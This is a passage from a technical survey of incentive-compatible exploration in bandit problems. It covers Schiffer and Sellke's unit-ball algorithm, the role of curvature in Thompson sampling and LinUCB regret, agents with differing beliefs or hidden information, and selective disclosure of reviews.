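| Agents until Thompson sampling is ε-BIC | d²⁹/(r¹⁶ε²) | d³⁹/(r²⁶ε²) |

For the first entry in the second row, λ⁴ is r⁸/d¹² and c_v² is r⁴/d⁴, so the larger term of the bound is d⁵ × d¹²/r⁸ × d⁴/r⁴ = d²¹/r¹². The logarithm adds another factor of d because log(1/p) = d × log(3/r).

These numbers are polynomial but far too large for any real platform. With d = 10 and r = 1, a single run could take 10²² agents even without the constants. Most of this comes from the proof's worst-case bounds on eigenvalues. For a uniform prior on the unit ball with d = 10, the variance c_v is 1/12 and the formula for λ gives at most 0.0000007. The algorithm therefore stops doubling at a tilt of less than 0.001, and the proof allows for up to 10²⁵ passes.

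### The prior that defeats the polytope

The theorem applies to the prior under which exploring Sellke's polytope takes exponentially many agents, since that prior is r-regular with r = 1/(2√d). Its entries are independent, each with variance at least 3/(16d), so c_v is of order 1/d, much better than the general value for r-regular priors. The bound for one run is then about d¹⁶ with the larger λ and d²⁰ with the smaller one.

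Ignoring constants, these upper bounds for the ball fall below the lower bound for the polytope only once d is in the hundreds, so at d = 100 the bounds alone don't show that the ball is easier. To see how the mechanism works in that case, suppose the principal already knows the first 99 entries and wants data on the last.

The known directions look worthless about as rarely on the ball as on the polytope. The largest probability this event can have in every case is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, which gives a first tilt of about 10⁻¹². Because ℓ*₁₀₀ varies little compared with the length of the prior mean, doubling a tilt takes a group of about 35,000 agents. After 36 doublings the tilt is about 0.05, large enough for 400 agents to supply one unit of data. The total is about 1.3 million agents, compared with at least 2.4 billion on the polytope.

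### From the first data to low regret

The complete method runs the exploration algorithm until the data reach the level at which Thompson sampling becomes ε-BIC, d⁴/(r²ε²) up to logarithms, and then uses Thompson sampling for everyone else. The bound on the first phase holds in every case, so the principal can fix the time of the switch in advance and fill any spare rounds with exploit steps. An agent in the first phase loses at most 2, since rewards on the ball lie between −1 and 1 on average. Adding the known bound for Thompson sampling gives

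Bayesian regret ≤ poly(d, 1/r, 1/ε) + Õ(d√T)

where poly stands for some polynomial and Õ hides logarithms. The price of incentives is again additive, as for unrelated options, and for a large enough T it becomes negligible.

The first phase is exactly BIC, and only the second needs the tolerance ε. Schiffer and Sellke point out that if the first phase may also be ε-BIC, the principal can skip InitialExploration and drop the first condition on the prior. The principal can then skip the doubling as well. With ε = 0.01, the principal can recommend actions with a tilt of 0.14 on a fixed schedule, covering each new direction in turn and tilting equally often both ways. Agents learn nothing from a fixed schedule, and each expects to lose at most 1 − √(1 − 0.14²), or just under 0.01. About 51 agents supply one unit of data in a direction. For general ε, this schedule needs on the order of d⁵/(r²ε³)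 agents to reach the level that Thompson sampling requires, compared with d²⁹/(r¹⁶ε²) or more in the table. The elaborate algorithm is therefore worthwhile only if agents will not accept any expected loss.

For such agents, the principal can also replace the second phase by repeating the exploration algorithm for a number of rounds proportional to √T, then recommending the best action given all its data to everyone else. Every step is an exploit step, so the method is exactly BIC. An agent's loss on the ball is proportional to the squared error in the principal's estimate of ℓ*, and that error shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The later agents' total loss is therefore also of order √T, although it is multiplied by a very large polynomial in d and 1/r. Without curvature, separating exploration from exploitation in this way usually gives regret of order T^(2/3).

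Schiffer and Sellke bound the frequentist regret by poly(d, 1/r, 1/ε) + Õ(d^(3/2) √T). The larger power of d comes from analyses of a modified algorithm, as Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) explain in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*. This algorithm widens the posterior by a factor of about √d before drawing from it, so that the draw is optimistic often enough for the regret proof to work. But Sellke's proof that agents follow Thompson sampling requires the draw to have the same distribution as ℓ*, so it does not cover the widened version.

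Without the widening, the algorithm can fail on some action sets. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) concludes that widening of this order is necessary when the posterior is much wider in some directions than in others. In the known bad examples, the plain algorithm keeps choosing an action that loses reward and gives no information.

The ball has no corners or flat faces, and Abeille and colleagues proved that on such action sets the plain algorithm has frequentist regret of order d√T × log T. With d = 10 and a million agents, replacing d^(3/2) by d reduces the bound from about 32,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their theorem covers draws from a normal distribution around the least-squares estimate, which Thompson sampling uses if the prior and the noise are normal. Under an r-regular prior, the posterior is a normal distribution cut off at the edge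 of the convex body, so the result does not carry over directly.

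## Which kind of curvature matters, and does it help beyond the ball?

The unit ball has no corners, so any change in the direction of an agent's posterior mean changes her best action. It also has no flat faces, so a small change in direction changes that action only slightly. Schiffer and Sellke's theorem covers a set with both properties, so it does not show which of them the algorithm needs.

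### A rounded square and a lens

If we replace the corners of a square whose sides lie at distance 1 from the origin with quarter circles of radius 0.1, the resulting shape has flat faces but no corners. The overlap of two discs of radius 1, centred at (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), is a lens with corners at (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0) but no flat faces. The table shows the best action for several mean beliefs about ℓ*.

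| Mean belief | Disc | Rounded square | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.01) | (1.00, −0.01) | (1.00, −0.90) | (0.80, 0) |
| (1, 0.01) | (1.00, 0.01) | (1.00, 0.90) | (0.80, 0) |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.99, 0.94) | (0.80, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.97, 0.97) | (0.71, 0.11) |
| (1, 1.1) | (0.67, 0.74) | (0.97, 0.97) | (0.67, 0.14) |

On the square, a tiny turn in the agent's belief can move her action along a whole side, but on the lens she stays at the corner until the second entry of her belief exceeds 0.75.

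The support function describes both effects. It gives the reward that an agent with mean belief m expects from her best action:

J(m) = max ⟨A, m⟩ over all A in the action set

Let J(m) be the highest expected reward any action gives when the mean belief is m. The gradient of J is the best action. For the unit ball, J(m) = |m|. At a flat face J has a kink, because the best action jumps from one end of the face to the other. At a corner J is linear over a range of beliefs, because the best action stays the same.

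Abeille and colleagues use this function to state what they mean by a well-curved set. They require constants 0 < a ≤ b and some norm such that, for all m and m′,

(a/2) ‖m − m′‖² ≤ J(m)² − J(m′)² − ⟨∇J²(m′), m − m′⟩ ≤ (b/2) ‖m − m′‖²

J² is smooth when the set is strongly convex, and strongly convex when the set is smooth. If the set has a corner, a is zero, and if it has a flat face, b is infinite. The ratio Q = b/a equals 1 for the unit ball and for every ellipsoid centred at the origin.

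### What the growth loop needs

In the growth loop, a weak signal tilts the action slightly, and the rewards from the tilted action give a stronger signal. The loop therefore needs small changes in belief to change the action. When the belief turns by a small angle, the best action moves by that angle times the radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary of the action set at that point.

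Suppose, as in the earlier disc example, that the principal knows the reward of the action that looks best under the prior and has a standard normal prior for the perpendicular direction. If the prior mean has length 1, a group of n agents multiplies a small tilt by about 0.8 × radius × √n.

| Best action under the prior | Radius of curvature | Agents per group for 2.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
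| Any boundary point of the disc | 1 | 9 |
| Rounded corner of the square | 0.1 | 900 |
| Tip of an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 90,000 |
| Corner of the lens | 0 | the tilt stays at zero |
| Middle of the square's side | infinite | no growth needed |

In the last row, agents are indifferent among all points on the side, so the principal can recommend (1, 0.9) to the first agent. Flat faces thus make the first data easier to collect, while corners stop the loop and sharp bends slow it down.

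A unique outward normal at every boundary point is not quite enough either. The set of points with |x₁|^(4/3) + |x₂|^(4/3) ≤ 1 has no corners, but its radius of curvature at (1, 0) is zero. An agent with belief (1, 0.001) takes an action whose second entry is only about 0.001³, or one billionth. The loop would need more than a trillion agents per group to keep the belief's tilt of 0.001 from shrinking.

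This shape fails the condition set by Abeille and colleagues, although they list it among their examples. J² at (1, t) is √(1 + t⁴), which for small t exceeds its linear approximation by only about t⁴/2, while the condition requires at least a multiple of t². A similar calculation rules out every exponent except 2.

These figures for other shapes are unproved extrapolations from the disc. Schiffer and Sellke prove their result only for the unit ball. They attribute it to smoothness, since their method relies on the map from beliefs to best actions being expansive. They expect the method to work for other smooth bodies, but no such extension seems to have appeared since.

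Ellipsoids centred at the origin need no new proof, however. Every action in an ellipsoid is By for some y in the unit ball and a fixed invertible matrix B. Its reward is ⟨By, ℓ*⟩ = ⟨y, Bᵀℓ*⟩, so the principal can run the ball algorithm for the unknown vector Bᵀℓ* and recommend By instead of y. Agents face the same choice in different coordinates, so the algorithm stays BIC. The conditions on the prior still hold, but their constants get worse as the shortest axis shrinks or the longest grows.

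Other smooth bodies are harder to handle because a change of belief about explored directions can tilt the best action out of the explored space, and this might cancel the tilt that the signal was meant to create. The ball avoids this problem because its best action points in the same direction as the belief. Schiffer and Sellke's lemmas do not rule out the cancellation, because they allow the beliefs about explored directions to move by an amount of the same order as the signal.

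A natural remedy is to fit an ellipsoid to the boundary near the action that looks best under the prior, and to measure tilts in coordinates that turn this ellipsoid into a ball. Only this part of the boundary should matter, because the loop's beliefs stay close to the prior mean while the signal is weak. The remedy should work even for the lens if the prior mean points straight up, because the boundary there is an arc of radius 1. A proof would have to control the difference between the body and the ellipsoid.

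### What flat faces cost later

Flat faces matter once the principal uses its data to choose actions. Suppose ℓ* is (1, 0.001) and the estimate is (1, −0.001). On the disc, acting on the estimate loses 0.000002. On the rounded square, acting on it means choosing the wrong end of the side, which loses 0.0018. The loss is proportional to the squared error on the disc, but to the error itself on the square.

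After N rounds of exploration the error is of order 1/√N, so the remaining agents lose about T/N in total on the disc and T/√N on the square. The best choice of N gives frequentist regret of order √T on the disc and T^(2/3) on the square. Under a prior with a bounded density, however, ℓ* is rarely close enough to perpendicular to a side to cause the larger loss, so the average loss on the square is also of the order of the squared error.

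*Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) proves that alternating between exploration and exploitation gives regret of order d√T on strongly convex sets, where the best action changes at most in proportion to the change in the direction of ℓ*. This condition holds exactly when the set is an intersection of balls of equal radius, so the lens qualifies despite its corners. The paper also proves that on the unit sphere, once T ≥ d², every algorithm has regret of at least 0.006 × d√T for some ℓ*, so curvature does not make the worst case easier than order d√T.

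A principal with myopic agents needs an action set without corners to collect the first data, and one without flat faces to exploit that data with such low regret.

### Curvature when nobody can refuse

In ordinary linear bandits, where the algorithm chooses every action, curvature links low regret to exploration. In *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets*, Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) assume that, near the best action, the boundary of the action set looks like part of an ellipsoid. They show that the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix M then grows at least like √n for any algorithm with expected regret of order √n over n rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

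The rough argument is that an algorithm with only λ units of data in direction u cannot distinguish ℓ* from ℓ* + δu when δ is about 1/√λ. On a curved set, the best actions for these two vectors are about δ apart. An algorithm that plays close to the best action for one vector loses about δ² per round if the other is the true one, or about n/λ over n rounds. For this loss to be at most of order √n, λ must be at least of order √n. At a corner, both vectors have the same best action, so the algorithm loses nothing by confusing them.

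The error in the estimate of ℓ* therefore shrinks like n^(−1/4), to about 0.03 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. Banerjee and colleagues use this to group bandit problems with similar parameters without deliberate exploration.

Abeille and colleagues show how Thompson sampling explores. Suppose ℓ* has length 1, the noise has variance 1, and the least explored direction has λ units of data. The posterior draw then has a variance of about 1/λ in that direction. On the ball, the action points in the same direction as the draw, so each round adds about 1/λ to λ. As a result, λ reaches about √(2t) after t rounds, or 1,400 after a million. The loss per round is of order d/λ, which adds up to order d√T over T rounds. The proofs that widen the posterior use only the optimistic draws, and so ignore the information gained from the others.

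Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026) note in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* that the known bound for Thompson sampling on general action sets is still of order d^(3/2) × √T. They simplify the proof by replacing the random part of each action's estimated reward with its absolute value, but get the same power of d.

LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, is deterministic. It estimates ℓ* by regularised least squares and picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus of

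α × √(AᵀV⁻¹A)

where V is the data matrix M plus a small multiple of the identity. The bonus is largest for actions that point in poorly explored directions. The standard analysis sets α to a width β of order √(d log T), so that a region of plausible parameters contains ℓ* with high probability. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, a November 2026 paper by Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, proves that any fixed α > 0 works on sets that satisfy the curvature condition above. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

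Q × (α² + β²)/α × √(dT)

up to iterated logarithms. At α = β this is Q × d√(T log T), which improves the older bound by a factor of √(log T), or about 3.7 for a million rounds.

The proof shows that on the ball, after a short initial period, the smallest eigenvalue λ of V is at least of order α√(t/d), without assuming that the region contains ℓ*. Even a small bonus shifts the action slightly towards poorly explored directions, and λ doubles within about dλ²/α² rounds.

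The simulations used the unit ball with d = 10, β = 20 and 16,300 rounds, with 48 runs for each of six values of α from β/256 to 2β. Regret and the smallest eigenvalue both grew like √t for every α, even for α up to β/16, where the region missed ℓ* in almost every round. Regret was lowest at α = β/4, about 40% less than at α = β, although the region missed ℓ* in about three quarters of the rounds.

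The same paper shows that LinUCB can fail on a diamond. Suppose the corners are (±1, 0) and (0, ±0.5), and ℓ* = (0.25, 1). The best action, (0, 0.5), earns 0.5, while (1, 0) earns 0.25. LinUCB starts on the long axis because the initial bonus there is α, compared with α/2 on the short axis. After a few trials it estimates a reward of about 0.25 for (1, 0), while its estimate for (0, 0.5) is still zero. If α is at most 3/16, the bonus for (0, 0.5) is below 0.1, too small to make up the difference. With a noise standard deviation of 1/8, LinUCB then never leaves the long axis in nearly half of all runs, and in those runs it loses at least 0.25 per round. The paper presents curvature as sufficient to prevent this but does not claim that it is necessary.

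### Does the better bound carry over to myopic agents?

Using the bound of Abeille and colleagues would lower the frequentist regret bound of Schiffer and Sellke's complete method by a factor of √d, but the prior has to meet the conditions of two theorems. One is Sellke's theorem that agents accept Thompson sampling, and the other is the theorem of Abeille and colleagues, which requires draws spread symmetrically around the least-squares estimate.

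A normal prior centred on zero, with equal variance in every direction, meets both requirements, because Sellke's main estimate also covers centred normal priors. But agents then expect zero reward from every action, so the principal can collect its first data on a fixed schedule. The elaborate exploration algorithm is useful only for off-centre priors. Sellke's theorem does not cover off-centre normal priors, and an r-regular prior leads to the cut-off posterior described earlier.

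The cut-off is probably harmless when ℓ* lies well inside the body. If ℓ* is at distance s from the edge, data of order d log T / s² in every direction should make it very unlikely that any draw made without the cut-off would land outside the body. The question is open when ℓ* is near the edge.

The action sets also differ, because Sellke handles continuous sets by recommending only actions from a finite grid, which has no curved boundary. So the published theorems do not yet together imply a frequentist bound of order d√T for a principal with myopic agents.

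LinUCB might be easier to combine with incentives, although none of these papers proposes it. Suppose its estimate equals the posterior mean, as it does with normal noise and a suitable normal prior. If the data satisfy λ-spectral exploration, every bonus lies between 0 and α/√λ. For every possible history, the recommended action's posterior mean reward is therefore within α/√λ of the best, and the same bound holds on average for an agent who hears only the recommendation. LinUCB is then ε-BIC once λ ≥ (α/ε)², which is 100 for α = 1 and ε = 0.1. The regret bound assumes an estimate that starts from zero with no data, so its proof would need checking for a prior with a nonzero mean and for a start with existing data.

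### Why greed still has no guarantee

When α = 0, LinUCB always takes the action that looks best, as fully informed myopic agents would. The regret bound grows without limit as α approaches zero, and greedy play can indeed fail on the ball even after a good start.

Suppose agents share a normal prior centred on zero with equal variance in every direction, and the principal publishes k observations along each axis. The next agent takes the unit vector e in the direction of the estimate. Since the earlier data are spread equally over all directions, her reward changes the estimate of ℓ* only along e. Every later agent therefore also takes e, or −e if bad rewards reverse the estimate, so the initial error in the direction never shrinks.

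With d = 10, k = 100 and ℓ* of length 1, each agent loses about 0.045 on average, which adds up to about 45,000 over a million agents. Regret grows in proportion to T unless the principal increases k with T.

On a curved action set, a change in belief changes the greedy action. But greedy play lacks Thompson sampling's random draws and LinUCB's bonus, which can change the action even when the belief stays the same.

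Greedy algorithms have guarantees when the available actions vary at random. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) proves regret of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithms, when random noise of size σ perturbs the actions in every round. On a fixed action set, the evidence for greedy play is empirical. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a simulation on the unit ball in which greedy play had sublinear regret and did better than LinUCB. The paper finds more generally that greedy algorithms do best over relatively short horizons, where a small constant loss per round can add up to less regret than deliberate exploration.

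## Do the results hold when agents know or believe something else?

Schiffer and Sellke's algorithm for the unit ball computes what an agent will believe after hearing a recommendation. The result is correct only if she shares the principal's prior exactly, trusts the principal to run the announced algorithm, and has no other source of information. The model also assumes that all agents have the same preferences and follow a recommendation when indifferent.

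### Where the ball algorithm is fragile

The step that creates the first tilt is the most sensitive to what agents know or believe. In the earlier example, where ℓ*₁ is 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 otherwise, the principal recommends (0, 1) after a random event that makes the two values equally likely. The agent then expects zero reward from every action, so it follows the recommendation.

If the agent thinks the probability that ℓ*₁ = −1 is 0.0101 instead of 0.01, then after hearing "(0, 1)" she expects ℓ*₁ to be −0.005 and takes (−1, 0), which reveals nothing about ℓ*₂. Any disagreement about this probability, however small, has the same effect. Outside information moves her expectation further from zero. If she has seen a single earlier reward of 1 from (1, 0), with noise of variance 1, then after hearing "(0, 1)" she expects ℓ*₁ to be 0.76 and takes (1, 0).

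The doubling steps are less sensitive to agents' beliefs. An agent who believes that ℓ*₂ has variance 0.8 instead of 1 responds to a weak signal with a smaller tilt. With groups of nine, the tilt then grows by a factor of 1.9 per phase instead of 2.4, provided the principal and later agents know how she responds. But these steps require all agents to have the same ℓ*, because the principal averages a group's rewards and subtracts rewards that earlier agents earned.

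Commitment matters because the principal would learn faster by cheating and recommending (0, 1) even in the 98% of cases when the event does not happen. If agents suspected this, they would go back to expecting 0.98 from (1, 0) and refuse the recommendation. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, think research on incentivised exploration cannot make progress without some form of commitment.

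The agent who tries (0, 1) is also indifferent between all actions. In the example with two options, slightly lowering the cutoff gave agent 2 a strict reason to comply, but no similar change works here. Until someone tries the vertical direction, an agent either strictly prefers a horizontal action or finds all actions equally good. If agents break ties in favour of (1, 0), nobody ever explores. Correlation between the entries can remove this problem, since the event may then lead an agent to expect a nonzero reward from the new direction.

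Schiffer and Sellke note that the event is unnecessary if agents accept a small expected loss. The agents' beliefs must still be close enough to the prior to keep their losses within what they will accept.

### Replacing the prior with a regret guarantee

*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* drops the assumption of a shared prior. Agents may disagree with each other, and the principal doesn't need to know anything about their beliefs. However, each agent must be unsure of her position in the order of arrival.

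The argument rests on swap regret. To compute it, take the rounds in which the algorithm recommended each option separately, and work out how much better some replacement would have done in those rounds. Suppose an algorithm runs for 100 rounds and recommends options 1 and 2 in 50 rounds each, with these average rewards:

| Rounds | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends option 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
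| Algorithm recommends option 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The algorithm earns 55 in total and the best single option earns 50, so the algorithm has no ordinary regret. But replacing option 1 with option 3 whenever the algorithm recommends option 1 would earn another 10, so its swap regret is 10, or 0.1 per round.

An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in the line makes the same calculation. If she hears "option 1", she expects 0.2 more from option 3. BIC rules out such a gain for each agent at her own place in line, while zero swap regret rules it out on average over all places. The two conditions are the same for an agent whose place is uniformly random.

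Real algorithms have some swap regret, so agents can only be promised a small loss. Let X be the average swap regret per round, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each place is. Her expected gain from ignoring "option i" is at most

X / (probability that she hears "option i")

In the example this is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The bound is useless for options that the algorithm hardly ever recommends, which is why the paper needs conditions on what agents believe:

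- **Every option might be clearly best.** With probability at least α, the option beats each of the others by at least Δ, on average over the places where the agent might be.
- **Rewards change slowly.** No mean reward changes by more than ρ from one round to the next. In the standard model ρ is zero.
- **Her place in line is uncertain.** She thinks she is equally likely to be at any of L consecutive places, and this belief is independent of what she believes about rewards.

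The first condition guarantees that the agent hears each option often enough. When option i is best by Δ, recommending any other option adds at least Δ to the regret, so an algorithm with average regret X recommends other options in at most a fraction X/Δ of rounds. The agent therefore hears "option i" with probability at least α(1 − X/Δ). If rewards hardly change, the best option stays the same for a long time, and ordinary regret can replace swap regret.

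Existing bandit algorithms keep regret low on every stretch of rounds at once. The paper uses one whose regret on any stretch is at most of order √(TK log(TK)), where K is the number of options. For unchanging rewards, following it is then an approximate equilibrium: if all the others follow, no agent can gain more than

ε = X / (α(1 − X/Δ)), with X ≈ √(TK log(TK)) / L + 2√(2 log(2K) / L)

The second part of X allows for randomness in individual rewards. As T grows, ε goes to zero if L grows faster than √(T log T).

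The paper contrasts an agent who knows that she is customer 113,495 with one who knows her place only to within about 500. For realistic numbers, the formula requires much more uncertainty than this. With two options, α = Δ = 0.1, and a constant of 1 in the regret bound, ε is about 0.1 for a million agents who have no idea of their place. If they can narrow it down to 100,000 places, ε exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a billion agents and a window of 100 million, ε is 0.025. Tuning the algorithm to windows of 100,000 lowers ε to 0.35 for any T, but the algorithm may then have high regret over the whole sequence.

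The results can also hold when agents believe that rewards drift, provided they are very unsure of their place in the sequence. A uniform belief over a million places is a mixture of uniform beliefs over shorter windows, and a guarantee that holds for each window also holds for the mixture. Rewards therefore only need to stay nearly constant within a window somewhat longer than √T, even if they change a great deal over the whole sequence.

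None of this covers the unit ball, because the theorems require finitely many options. On the ball, no action beats all the others by a fixed margin. A finite grid of K actions avoids this problem, but only one grid point can be the best, so α is at most 1/K and the bound on ε is at least K times X. In ten dimensions, a grid that comes within 0.5 of every unit vector needs more than 4,000 points, and this number grows exponentially with the dimension d.

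### Agents who secretly know more

Hiding past outcomes fails if agents can find them out. Chakarov and colleagues study this in the earlier example where option 1 pays an unknown amount x between 0 and 1 and option 2 is worth 0.4 on average. Each agent now has a 50% chance of seeing the whole history, and the principal cannot tell which agents have seen it.

When x is above 0.4, an informed agent who is told to take option 2 knows that she would get more from option 1. If the principal may send only recommendations that every agent would want to follow, informed or not, it can never recommend option 2 in these cases. Nobody then tries option 2, and the average loss is 0.072 per agent, the same as under full disclosure.

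The principal can avoid this loss by letting informed agents refuse. It runs the scheme with a cutoff of 0.799 as before, and if an agent ignores a recommendation, the principal repeats it to the next agent. On average, the principal meets one informed agent before an uninformed one complies. Apart from an empty message to agent 1, it still sends only recommendations.

Uninformed agents have to take the possible refusals into account. Agent 3 hears "option 2" in the following cases:

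| Payoff of option 1 | What happened to agent 2 | Contribution to agent 3's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | She tried option 2 and it paid 1 | +0.128 |
| 0.4 to 0.799 | She was uninformed, tried option 2 and it paid 1 | +0.032 |
| 0.4 to 0.799 | She was informed and refused | −0.040 |
| Above 0.799 | The principal recommended option 1 to her | −0.100 |

The total is +0.020, so agent 3 follows the recommendation. After a refusal, x must be above 0.4 and option 2 is worse on average, which Chakarov and colleagues overlook when they argue that option 2 is the better choice at each stage of the scheme. The scheme works because agent 3 cannot tell whether there has been a refusal. The gain rises to 0.11 for agent 4. Total regret is about 0.58 however many agents there are, compared with 0.508 when nobody has outside information.

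If every agent sees the history, the principal's messages don't help. Agents take option 1 whenever x is above 0.4, whatever the principal tells them.

### What agents do when several actions are reasonable

Outside information also makes it harder to define a rational choice. An agent who does not know what earlier agents had heard may be unable to assign probabilities to what they did. Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action is at least as good in every scenario the agent considers possible, and better in at least one. The scenarios cover every prior she thinks might be right and every reasonable way earlier agents might have behaved.

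The simplest case is a tie, where agents expect both options to pay the same on average. Suppose option 1 always pays 0.5 and option 2 pays a fixed amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Agent 1 may take either, and the principal cannot influence her choice. If she takes option 2, the principal tells agent 2 what it paid. If she takes option 1, the principal sends agent 2 a random number between 0.5 and 1. An agent who sees a number above 0.5 does not know whether it is real. If it is, option 2 is better, and if not, the two are equally good on average, so she takes option 2. After two agents, the principal knows both payoffs. This scheme needs a richer message than a recommendation.

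The paper compares three kinds of agent. "Strict" agents follow a recommendation only if it is their one reasonable choice. "Obedient" agents follow any reasonable recommendation. "Free" agents take any reasonable action they like, and the principal may send them any message. The table shows, for five examples, whether average regret can go to zero.

| Example | Strict | Obedient | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
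| One prior, a tie at the start | no | yes | yes |
| One prior, half the agents secretly see the history | no | no | yes |
| One prior, all agents see the history | no | no | no |
| Two possible priors, two options | no | yes | yes |
| Two possible priors, three options | no | yes | no |

Each row is a single example, so the first column does not show that strict incentives always fail, and they work in the original example with two options. Requiring strict incentives makes little difference when there is no tie at the start. If option 2 has reward 1 with probability only 0.1, the principal can recommend it to agent 2 whenever x is below 0.1, and with some probability p otherwise. Obedient agents accept any p up to and including 1/81, while strict agents need p to be below 1/81.

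In the last row, option 3 pays 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. Under one prior, option 1 pays nothing and option 2 pays 0.5. Under the other, these payoffs are swapped. Obedient agents try option 3 and, if it pays 0.25, try option 1, which also reveals what option 2 pays. Free agents may all stay with option 3, because either of the others might pay nothing. If they do, then in the half of cases where option 3 pays 0.25, every agent gets 0.25 less than the best option pays, forever.

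A tolerance for small losses can also work against the principal. Suppose option 1 pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and option 2 pays either slightly less or slightly more than 0.5, for an average just below 0.5. An agent who maximises expected payoff takes option 1 and reveals its payoff. Agents who choose freely and ignore small differences may all take option 2, so nobody finds out whether option 1 pays 1. The ε-BIC condition assumes that agents use their tolerance to follow recommendations. If they used it to stick to a habit instead, the schedule of slightly tilted actions on the ball would fail.

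Chakarov and colleagues and *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* prove theorems but don't test these assumptions on human subjects, so their results don't show which kind of agent people most resemble.

### Agents with different tastes

Immorlica and colleagues let each agent's reward depend on her type, which is drawn at random. For example, a restaurant that suits a meat-eater may not suit a vegan. In this setting, the principal wants to learn the best option for every type.

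How well it can do so depends on whether it finds out the types. Consider two equally likely states of the world, two equally common types and two options with these rewards:

| State | Type | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 3 | 4 |
| A | Y | 2 | 0 |
| B | X | 2 | 0 |
| B | Y | 3 | 4 |

Both types expect 2.5 from option 1 and 2 from option 2, so agent 1 takes option 1. If the principal sees her type, her reward reveals the state. For example, a reward of 3 for type X means state A. The principal can then send everyone to the right option. If the principal never learns types, it sees 3 or 2 with equal probability in either state, so it learns nothing about the state however many agents take option 1. Nobody tries option 2, and half the agents get 1 less than they would from their better option.

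The principal can still incentivise exploration if it learns an agent's type only after the agent has chosen, for instance from a survey. It guesses the type at random, recommends the action it would recommend to an agent of that type, and uses the data only if the guess was right. With n types, this takes about n times as long.

In both cases the algorithm is exactly BIC, and total regret stays bounded as T grows. Regret is measured against the best option that each type could ever be persuaded to try, which may not be the best option overall. When types stay private, agents must tolerate a small loss, and regret grows like log T. These results assume finitely many types, options and states, and rewards without noise. They give no useful estimate of how long exploration takes.

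More variety among agents always helps if the principal learns their types, because what one type reveals may persuade another to explore. If types stay private, more variety can hurt. In the example, if all agents were type X, the first reward would reveal the state.

### Showing data instead of recommending

A principal can also choose which past data each agent sees and let her decide what to do. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) fixes in advance which earlier agents' results each agent will see, regardless of the outcomes. If she sees another agent's result, she also sees everything that agent saw. Her data are therefore the complete history of a smaller group, with no gaps that could reflect a hidden choice by the principal, so she can take them at face value.

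For example, a website could divide its first customers into 20 groups, show each group only its own reviews, and later show everyone all the reviews. Because individual meals vary, different groups settle on different restaurants. If each group has a 50% chance of missing the better restaurant, the chance that all 20 miss it is about one in a million.

With this approach, agents need not work out why the principal recommended something, but they must respond to averages in a predictable way. The principal also gives up control over individual choices.

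Differences in taste can produce some of the exploration. *Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li, 2025) studies two products of unknown quality and customers who differ in which one they like. If everyone sees all reviews, customers may abandon a good product after a few bad reviews, and those who would have preferred it lose out. The platform can almost always prevent this if each product would attract some customers before they see any reviews. It publishes nothing for a long fixed period, then releases everything. Customers in the silent period have no reviews to guide them, but their differing tastes keep both products in use.

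Withholding reviews works only if customers cannot find them elsewhere. Koh and Li point out that sites such as Trustpilot, which collect reviews of businesses in many industries, limit how selectively any one platform can disclose reviews.
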